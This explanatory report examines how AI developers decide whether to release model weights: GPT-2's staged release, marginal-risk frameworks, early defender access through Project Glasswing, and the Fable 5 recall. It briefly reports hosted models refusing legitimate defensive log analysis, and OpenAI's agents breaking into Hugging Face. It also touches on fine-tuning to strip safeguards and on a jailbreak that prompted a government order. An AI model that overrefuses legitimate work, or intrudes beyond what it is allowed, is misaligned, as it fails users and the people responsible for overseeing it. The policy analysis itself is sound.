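| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | There was no strong evidence of misuse so far |

Between stages, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, whether anyone was misusing the published versions, how soon others would release something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. It also gave larger versions to outside partners. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news articles. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. However, a person had first picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist probably would.

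Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned the model (trained it further on material they chose) and produced versions that wrote white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist propaganda.

Detecting such text proved difficult. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but thought a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate in real use. Suppose machines write 1% of a million posts. A detector that misclassifies 5% of each kind would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human-written ones. One that misclassifies only 0.1% of each would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 human-written ones.

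The Cornell team also asked people to rate the credibility of each version's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the next 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model. That reasoning was sound for this release but would be risky as a general rule, because a developer that compares each version only with the one before it can end up publishing a dangerous model after a series of small increases.

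### The copies and the critics

By then a copy of the full model was already public. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling built it using about $50,000 worth of computing time from Google. They argued that OpenAI's strategy could work only if the model was hard to replicate, and it wasn't. They also thought publishing their copy would help people detect machine-written text, since large language models were the best detectors available.

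Another programmer, Connor Leahy, trained his own copy in about a week, according to *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He chose not to publish the full-size version. In *Addendum* he reasoned that even an imperfect copy could save someone much of the computing needed to build a stronger one.

Some organisations followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI initially withheld the larger versions of Grover, a similar system. OpenAI's restraint may therefore have delayed some substitutes, though it could not stop all of them.

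The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group, thought OpenAI had handled the announcement badly, whether or not it was right to withhold the model. Journalists had tried the full model before most academics could, and some wrote about a coming robot apocalypse. OpenAI had published a list of possible dangers without rigorously assessing any of them, and outside researchers could not study those dangers without the model. EFF also feared that other companies would copy the decision and that AI research would become more secretive.

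EFF's best objection was to OpenAI's use of "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. A researcher who finds a software flaw keeps it quiet until the maker has fixed it. Nobody could fix society's vulnerability to fake news by a given date, so it was unclear what OpenAI was waiting for. OpenAI's later work with partners partly answered this objection by giving the delay a purpose.

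Other researchers were divided. Jeremy Howard of the teaching organisation fast.ai set out a case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), but said he did not know whether OpenAI should have released the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been easier to make and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth.

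### Why nothing much happened

The absence of large-scale misuse after a single release is weak evidence that OpenAI's warning was wrong, although that is one possible explanation. Suppose a pessimist had put the chance of large-scale misuse at 10% and an optimist at 1%. The pessimist would still have seen a 90% chance of no such misuse, and the optimist a 99% chance. The outcome favours the optimist by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, and it would take about 24 releases of similar models without large-scale misuse to raise the ratio to 10 to 1.

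The delay may also have helped, since it gave researchers time to study the model and made more people aware of machine-written text. But if the delay had been preventing a surge in propaganda, the surge should have come soon after November, when OpenAI's detector was still well short of the accuracy the company considered necessary. Greater public awareness could have prevented some harm, though nobody seems to have measured this.

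The most likely explanation is that GPT-2 was too weak to do much harm. It usually took a few tries to get a good sample, and even on familiar subjects only about half of its samples were reasonable. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. A propagandist would still have needed someone to sort through the output, and that person could have written the lies directly. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models became more reliable and coherent. If GPT-2 was too weak, its safe release is very weak evidence that releasing a stronger model would be safe.

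It is also possible that people misused GPT-2 without anyone noticing. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

In hindsight, the delay was probably a small case of excessive control. It prevented little harm but also did little damage, because researchers could work with smaller versions and had a copy of the largest one before the delay ended. It was still a reasonable choice in February 2019, because OpenAI could publish the weights later if its fears proved exaggerated, while a release could not be undone.

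### Marginal risk and how to measure it

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) apply the idea of marginal risk to published weights. They define this as how much an open foundation model (a general model that people adapt to many uses) increases the risk to society from deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search.

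They propose six steps for assessing it, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. The right column applies the steps to scam emails as an example.

| Step | Example: emails that trick hospital staff |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A criminal with little technical skill wants passwords, and uses the model to write a personal message to each employee |
| Analyse the existing risk without open models | Criminals already write such messages by hand or with hosted models |
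| Analyse the existing defences | Hospitals have spam filters, staff training and login codes sent to a phone |
| Show the marginal risk | Test whether messages from the open model fool more people than messages from existing tools |
| Analyse how hard the added risk is to defend against | Find out whether the filters can adapt, and how much that would cost |
| State the uncertainties and assumptions | Say, for example, that the test used volunteers who knew they were in a study |

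Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams. Most of the studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. The researchers disagreed partly because they had often analysed different parts of the problem. For example, one researcher may correctly find that a model writes convincing scams, while another correctly finds that filters stop most scams.

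The benefits of publishing weights should also be measured against alternatives such as hosted access. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company. Scientists can repeat an experiment with the same model years later, whereas companies regularly retire hosted ones. Some research, such as simulating how people behave on social media, needs a model without safety filters because it has to include toxic speech. But published weights often come without the training data, which scientists need to find out where a model's biases come from.

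Marginal risk has a weakness as a test for a long series of releases, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn each published a model that raised some danger by 2% over its existing level, each could truthfully call its contribution small, but together they would have raised the danger by about 22%. One remedy is to compare each model with what was available at a fixed date in the past, as well as with what is available now.

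### The case for keeping the strongest weights closed

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues agreed that open-source software had done far more good than harm. They thought AI models at the time were probably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks, but they expected that some models in the near future would be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially".

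Their main argument is that AI models differ from ordinary software in ways that favour attackers. Programmers can usually fix a flaw in an open-source program, and users can then install the fix. Finding out why a model behaves dangerously takes far more work, and there may be no simple fix. Even if the developer publishes a safer version, attackers have good reason to keep the old one. They can also fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards or add dangerous skills.

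Seger and colleagues think other arrangements can provide many of the benefits of openness. For example, a developer could give auditors and scientists deeper access to a hosted model, or let more people take part in decisions about it. Sharing the weights only with approved users is less reliable. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of Meta, which tried and failed in 2023 to limit who could use its LLaMA model.

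The two papers are less opposed than they seem, because someone can accept that nobody had shown much marginal risk from the open models of 2024 and also think that a much stronger model should stay closed. The main disagreement is over what to do with a new model whose marginal risk nobody has measured. Release is irreversible, so the case for caution is good when a model is far ahead of every open rival, but keeping a model closed will prevent very little harm if it only matches models that anyone can already download.

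In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, took a position between the two. It concluded that the evidence was not strong enough either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

This was a reasonable conclusion at the time, but monitoring may reveal a danger only after a developer has published a model's weights. Officials can then restrict later models, but they cannot recall the one that caused the problem. The NTIA's plan therefore depends on somebody testing each model thoroughly before its release. In its comment to the NTIA, OpenAI had recommended that such tests cover the changes a malicious user could make, including fine-tuning. It also suggested that if a model proved too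 dangerous to publish, society might have to strengthen its defences first.

### OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, for the second time in about a month. Silicon UK quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." He wanted more safety tests and did not know how long they would take. OpenAI delayed the model despite pressure from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap open-weight models had attracted enormous attention that January.

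OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, in August in two sizes. The smaller needs only 16 gigabytes of memory and the larger runs on a single 80-gigabyte processor, according to Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could by fine-tuning it for tasks related to biological threats and for hacking challenges. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It may have slightly increased what people could do in biology beyond what other open models already allowed.

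This was a much better test than anything OpenAI had done with GPT-2, because it covered what an attacker might turn the model into. It also compared the model with both open rivals and a fixed danger level, which helps prevent the gradual rise in accepted risk that comparing only with rivals allows. But it could only show what OpenAI's own researchers could achieve with 2025 methods, and people will still have the weights when better methods exist.

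### How far open models are behind

The time a developer gains by withholding weights depends partly on how soon somebody else will publish an equally capable model. In July 2026, AISI estimated the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at four to seven months. Its internal tests between January and September 2025 had put the gap at six to ten months. Some open models were also much cheaper to use. Commey reports AISI's estimates that one long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

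The tests on simulated networks covered only a handful of cases, and AISI has not published a breakdown by model for the 2025 range. The costs are advertised prices for running the model, so they leave out what an attacker would spend on staff and on finding a target.

Free weights may be useless to people without the equipment to run them. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, eleven days after opening hosted access. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised processors. A government agency or a cloud company can afford that many, but a small hospital probably cannot.

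Open models also helped defenders that month. Hugging Face's security team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by OpenAI's agents after they broke into the company. It first tried hosted models from unnamed companies, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team completed the work with GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers, which also kept the records private. This is good evidence that an open model can help when hosted ones refuse, though one incident is not enough to establish how often that happens. Commey notes that a defender could also run a vetted model on its own computers without the developer publishing the weights.

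### Who can find a substitute

Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar capability. Commey bases a mathematical model on this point. A well-funded attacker may steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign rival's model, while a small organisation defending its own network may have fewer options.

Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a steady rate, λ, per year. The chance that someone in the group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the model gives everyone the capability at once, so it raises their chance of having it by e^(−λt). With Commey's example rates, the results after one year are as follows.

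| Group | Rate per year | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Increase from releasing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Casual misusers | Close to 0 | Very long | Close to 0% | Nearly 100 percentage points |

If the choice concerned only sophisticated attackers and defenders, release would help defenders more, because more of the attackers would have found a substitute anyway. Withholding a model therefore does not always keep its capabilities from the most dangerous people. But the comparison depends on assumed rates of finding substitutes, and other rates reverse it. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, so release adds 82 percentage points for attackers and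 only 22 for defenders.

How useful the model is to each group also matters. With rates of 0.95 and 0.70, release adds more capability to attackers than to defenders after one year if the model is at least about 28% more useful to attackers.

Casual misusers, who would try something harmful only if it were easy, gain the most from release. Suppose one unit of capability lets defenders do as much good as it lets sophisticated attackers do harm. Defenders' advantage is then 50 − 39, or 11 points. If casual misusers as a group would do more than 11% as much harm with the same capability, that harm outweighs the advantage. A developer must also count any lasting harm from weights it cannot recall.

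For this reason, safeguards on open weights can be worth having even though experts can remove them. Commey's main example assumes that they deter 62% of casual misuse and reduce the value of defenders' work by 13%. Those numbers are also guesses, but the example illustrates how a safeguard can be useful without stopping everyone.

Commey compares four policies: permanent control, early access for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal safeguards. Early access gives defenders a useful head start only if they install protections before public release and before attackers find a substitute. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards was the best policy in 43.6%, early access for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities. The share for permanent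 control rose to 32.3% when Commey widened the range of assumptions and fell to 7.7% when he narrowed it.

The assumption that each group finds substitutes independently is probably the least realistic. When a rival publishes a comparable model, everyone can download it on the same day, including casual misusers. If that happens within AISI's four to seven months, withholding a model delays nearly everybody by roughly half a year. After a full year, withholding the model would make little difference to any group in the table, unless the rival's model had better safeguards or was too expensive to run.

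Better data could settle some of this. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers or different kinds of defenders take to get an adequate substitute, and AISI's gap between release dates does not measure this. There are no good figures for how long defenders need to turn access into working protection, how much more protection wider access produces, or how the cost of attacking compares with the cost of defending. The number of people who would cause harm only if a model were freely available is also unknown, as are the share of legitimate security work that hosted models block and the time it takes to get an exception. Developers and governments could collect much of this evidence, but Commey's calculation cannot replace it.

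### The export controls on encryption

The American export controls that Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a warning treated encryption software as a weapon, so companies needed a licence to send it abroad. The authorities investigated Phil Zimmermann, who had released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. Copies had soon reached other countries over the internet. The investigation ended without charges in January 1996, after about three years. During the investigation, MIT Press printed PGP's code as a book, which the controls did not cover. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

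The controls had much more effect on commercial products. Netscape offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit encryption keys, but its standard version for foreign customers was limited to 40-bit keys. Only about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys are possible, and in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found the key to one encrypted message in eight days by using a network of computers to try one key after another.

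The controls therefore delayed ordinary foreign customers and businesses the most, because they used whatever encryption came with their software. A foreign government or a careful criminal could use PGP instead. Intelligence agencies may have learned a lot while so much foreign traffic was weakly protected, but outsiders cannot weigh that benefit because the agencies have kept it secret.

The controls also weakened security long after the government lifted most of them in January 2000. Many websites and browsers continued to support the weak keys, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force some modern connections to use them.

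The comparison with AI fails in several respects. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so its spread made most of them safer, even though it also helped criminals hide. An AI model that finds software flaws directly helps attackers, and not everyone will repair those flaws in time. PGP also relied on published mathematics, and one programmer could write the first version. A leading AI model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so far fewer people can produce a substitute.

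People can use an AI model without having its weights. A small business today can use a hosted model through a web page, whereas a foreign shop in 1995 could not get strong encryption from a program that offered only weak keys. Keeping the weights closed therefore takes much less away from most users than the export controls on encryption did. The main exceptions are researchers who need to study or alter the model itself, organisations that cannot send their data to another company, and people whose legitimate requests the hosted models refuse.

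## Giving defenders access before the public

Giving defenders access first is a compromise between releasing a model immediately and restricting it indefinitely. It can avoid some of the harm of both, but only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers have a comparable model.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks the company had used the model to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected the same capability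 to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use it safely.

Project Glasswing, the access programme for the model, began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to search their own software and open-source projects for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

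The best-documented repairs are in the web browser Firefox. Version 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, had led to 22 fixes in version 148. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 flaws high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw.

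One of these 271 flaws alone would usually not be enough to break into a computer, because Firefox has several layers of defence. Mozilla also generally doesn't check whether an attacker could really use each flaw. The model was only partly responsible for the jump from 22 to 271, as Mozilla attributes its progress both to more capable models and to its own better methods of directing them and discarding false reports. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

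### From fifty partners to three tiers

On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also said that the company had not yet developed the safeguards it needed for a general release, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge.

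A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with its conservatively tuned filters, so it seems to have settled for safeguards that were strong but imprecise. Approved organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. Within days, a White House directive led Anthropic to disable both models, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports. By August the company was widening access to Mythos 5 again.

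On 6 October Anthropic replaced its separate arrangements with one programme in three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Users allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Organisations whose testers specialise in this work | 75 |
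| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government | 25 |

The Glasswing partners moved to the Specialized tier. Anthropic still forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and some other activities in every tier, and it normally keeps records of members' use so it can look for abuse.

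Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September. It first gave the model, without the usual guardrails, to vetted defenders in its Fairwind Program, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* (BOL News) reports that Google said it would use early testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards before a wider release, but gave no date. However, defenders who use the model without guardrails cannot test those guardrails. Paying API customers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan were due to get access next, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (Business Today).

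A head start gives defenders time to make repairs before everyone gets the model. Tiered access can last indefinitely, so it needs a different justification. It makes sense if a classifier cannot distinguish attackers from defenders by their requests alone and the developer therefore has to check who is asking.

### The precedent of vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers faced a similar timing problem long before AI could find software flaws. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who discovers a flaw tells the software's maker privately and waits before publishing the details. Publishing immediately would help attackers exploit the flaw before it was fixed, while keeping it secret forever would let the maker ignore it. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Oracle's Gambit* that, in the standard economic model, the best deadline for publication gives the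 maker enough time to fix the flaw but is short enough to make it hurry.

The usual deadline is 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension. If the maker finishes early, researchers normally wait about 45 days after the repair comes out, so that users have time to install it. According to Landolt and colleagues, the practice works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the maker repairs it before somebody else finds it, and users install the repair before attackers learn from it how to exploit the flaw.

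AI weakens all three conditions, because many people can now find the same flaw cheaply and the time between a repair and a working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Organisations in the software sector still take about 63 days on average to fix a known flaw. A shorter deadline would give attackers less time to find the flaw themselves, but many makers would not have finished a repair when the details came out. Limiting who has the model that finds the flaws is another way to gain time.

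The comparison with vulnerability disclosure fits Mythos Preview better than it fitted GPT-2, since a software maker can repair a flaw by a certain date. But disclosure usually concerns one flaw and one maker, whereas Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws at once, and volunteers had to repair some of them.

### Why the gap matters more than the level

Landolt and colleagues treat the release decision as a game between an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and can give its new model to both sides at once, withhold it from both for 48 weeks, or give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker. The defender and attacker then race over one or more flaws.

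The defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and publish it. Users install the repair gradually, and full coverage takes another nine weeks. The attacker has to find the flaw and develop a way to use it, or can learn from the published repair. Most steps take one or more attempts. Each side makes one attempt a week, and the chance of success depends on which AI model it has. If the chances for the successive steps are p₁, p₂ and so on, the average time to complete them is:

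Weeks needed = 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + …

The table applies this formula to the paper's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 (the older model) and Mythos Preview (the newer one). It covers a single flaw and leaves out attacks that start from a published fix.

| Who has the newer model | Attacker is ready after | Defender publishes a repair after | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
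| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model makes both faster, but the attacker gains more. The attacker has fewer steps to complete, and the largest estimated improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is in developing attacks. The defender gets ahead only by having access first. Even then, the attacker is ready before all users have installed the repair, so early access reduces the damage but does not prevent it.

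The results of the full game were similar. When both sides always had the same model, replacing GPT-4o with Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's losses fell only slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2 units. One unit is the damage from a week's attack on systems with no repair installed. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker only Opus 4.6, losses fell to 9.5 units and the frequency of attacks to 0.26.

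Landolt and colleagues tested how much the results depended on their estimates by varying the estimates at random and solving the game for a single flaw 150 times for each new model. The range of head starts below covers the middle 80% of results.

| Older and newer model | Early access was best in | Median best head start | Range | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o4-mini | 87% of runs | 25 weeks | 8–36 weeks | 41% |
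| o4-mini, Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 weeks | 9–25 weeks | 32% |
| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 weeks | 2–15 weeks | 14% |
| Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 weeks | 9–15 weeks | 23% |

These percentages depend on estimates of what each AI model can do, which came from another language model, GPT-5.1. The researchers had it play five security experts, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and gave them benchmark results and the developers' own reports. Each expert estimated the chance of completing each step in a week. Nobody measured how fast real attackers or defenders work with these models. The random variation reflects how much the five experts disagreed, and because GPT-5.1 played all of them, they may share the same mistakes. The percentages are also not the probability that early access is the right policy.

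The recommended length is especially uncertain. With two flaws instead of one, the best head start for Mythos Preview doubles from 12 weeks to 24. The game can include at most three flaws, while Anthropic's partners faced thousands. The penalty for delay is also an assumption, although early access remained best across the range of penalties that the researchers tried. Fable 5 came out nine weeks after Project Glasswing began, but the game doesn't show that this head start was too short, because Fable 5 had filters, which the game leaves out.

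The result about the gap is more believable, because defenders have more to do than attackers. That result could change if AI made testing and installing repairs much faster. In the game, the defender's losses depended most on the speed of testing and writing repairs, so help with that work may be as useful as a longer head start.

### Whether defenders can finish in time

The game assumes that attackers are stuck with the older model until the developer releases the new one. Commey drops this assumption. The chance that defenders meet his condition, by protecting their systems before both the public release and the arrival of a substitute, is:

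μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish, λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the head start in years. Suppose a defender needs three months on average (μ = 4) and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year (λ = 0.95). A three-month head start (τ = 0.25) then succeeds about 57% of the time.

| What changes | Chance of success |
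|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% |
| The head start lasts six months | 74% |
| The defender needs only a month and a half | 80% |
| The head start lasts six months, and attackers need six months on average to find a substitute | 63% |

In this example, doubling the defender's speed helps more than doubling the head start. Even with an unlimited head start, the defender would succeed only 81% of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. The last row roughly matches the early end of Anthropic's prediction that rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months.

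The formula describes one typical defender, and protecting a whole economy is much harder. If ten defenders each needed three months on average and worked independently, the chance that all ten finished within three months would be about 1%, even if no attacker ever found a substitute. Commey also leaves out repairs that don't work and leaks from the organisations with early access.

He recommends that the head start last until defenders achieve concrete results, such as tested repairs and protected systems. This is better than a fixed date if the developer also sets a final deadline. Without a deadline, a few slow organisations could delay the release for everyone else.

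### Repairs that lag behind discoveries

Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its figures show how far repairs can fall behind.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| Outside security firms or Anthropic checked it | 1,752 |
| The flaw was real | 1,587 |
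| The flaw was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported a serious flaw to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had repaired it | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that only the model had rated, because some maintainers asked to receive reports before they were checked. Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the original 6,202 to be real and serious, and maintainers had made repairs equal to about 2% of that number. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* gives a slightly higher figure of 97 repairs. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

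Critics can reasonably say that early access achieves little if defenders use it to find flaws they have no time to fix. A joint report by three security organisations, quoted by CyberScoop, warned that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" as attackers used AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could fix them.

Anthropic replies that in May maintainers still had most of the 90 days for repairs left, and that it probably missed some repairs they had not announced. Companies can also repair their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security product repaired more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public. Many of the flaws would exist whether or not Anthropic looked for them, and finding them first at least lets maintainers start with the most serious ones.

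The reply would be stronger if the people doing the repairs had more help. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house meant to check and rank flaws found with AI and pass them to the right defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly this leads to repairs.

### Small defenders and the risk of leaks

By early June, just over 200 companies and governments had access to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The programme started with companies such as Apple and JPMorganChase, which seem to need help least.

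But small organisations can benefit without using the model. Every Firefox user could install the 271 repairs. Anthropic estimated that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If the aim is to protect as many people as possible, it makes sense to begin with the makers of widely used software. That approach does little for a hospital that runs its own programs or has no staff to install repairs.

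Anthropic later lowered some of the barriers. In August it offered open-source developers $35 million in usage credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Since October, individual researchers and maintainers with a paid plan and proof of identity have been able to apply for the Defense tier, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. A maintainer can manage these requirements, but a village school would still have no one who knows how to use the model.

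Wider access also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation had an independent 0.1% chance of letting an attacker in during the head start, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200. If the developer hosts the model, it can limit the damage by ending a thief's access. Google forbids Fairwind partners to share or resell their access. Anthropic requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls in its two higher tiers.

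A leaked list of unrepaired flaws would be harder to deal with, because nobody could take the information back from a thief. In May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers. Such a list would remain dangerous until the flaws were repaired, so slow repairs also make leaks worse.

### Commercial advantage and the charge of marketing

Early access can be worth a lot of money. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the first partners, and all three sell security products in competition with firms that had to wait. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Commey adds that restricting access protects a developer's revenue, its usage data and its customers' dependence on it, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer.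 A company could therefore keep restrictions after the security reason for them has gone.

Large security firms are obvious candidates for early access because they protect many customers, so these advantages do not make it a bad policy. But the advantages are a reason to publish criteria, allow appeals and have an outside body decide who gets in. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation might eventually run this kind of work. The October programme has published criteria and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but Anthropic still makes most of the decisions and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

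Others suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to advertise the model. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) reports that after the April announcement, people argued over whether Mythos Preview marked a new era of hacking or was an ordinary improvement that Anthropic had overstated. Calling a model too powerful for the public attracts attention, and outsiders could not test the claim without access to the model.

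Mozilla's results are the best answer to this. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the 271 flaws found in Firefox "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla worked closely with Anthropic and was not a neutral judge, but it fixed the flaws in code anyone can read and published a sample of the reports. AISI also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

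OpenAI's behaviour is weaker evidence. On 30 April it limited its own GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, after "dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos", according to a TechCrunch headline quoted by the website AppSec Santa (2026). OpenAI may have concluded that the danger was real, or it may have seen that exclusivity attracts customers.

A warning can be true and also be good advertising, so the better test is whether outsiders can confirm the claim. Outsiders have largely confirmed the discovery of flaws in Firefox. They have confirmed much less of Anthropic's wider count of more than 10,000 serious flaws in its partners' software, because most of the details were still secret in May to protect users.

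## The recall of Claude Fable 5 and who may stop a release

Outsiders have been able to check much less about the recall of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the model from all users three days after launch because of a US government order. The government did not publish its reasons, so most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic itself.

### From launch to return

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable was open to everyone and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had applied to any model. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to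 suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, AISI, private firms and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive, effective immediately, to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. Export controls restrict the goods and technology that a company may pass to foreigners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

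On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, with added limits that Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes as a response to the government's concerns.

The main addition was a classifier that Anthropic trained to block the behaviour that prompted the order. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company promised to give government agencies early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the industry. These promises give officials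 more information and more time for testing, but not the power to block a release.

### What Anthropic and the government have said

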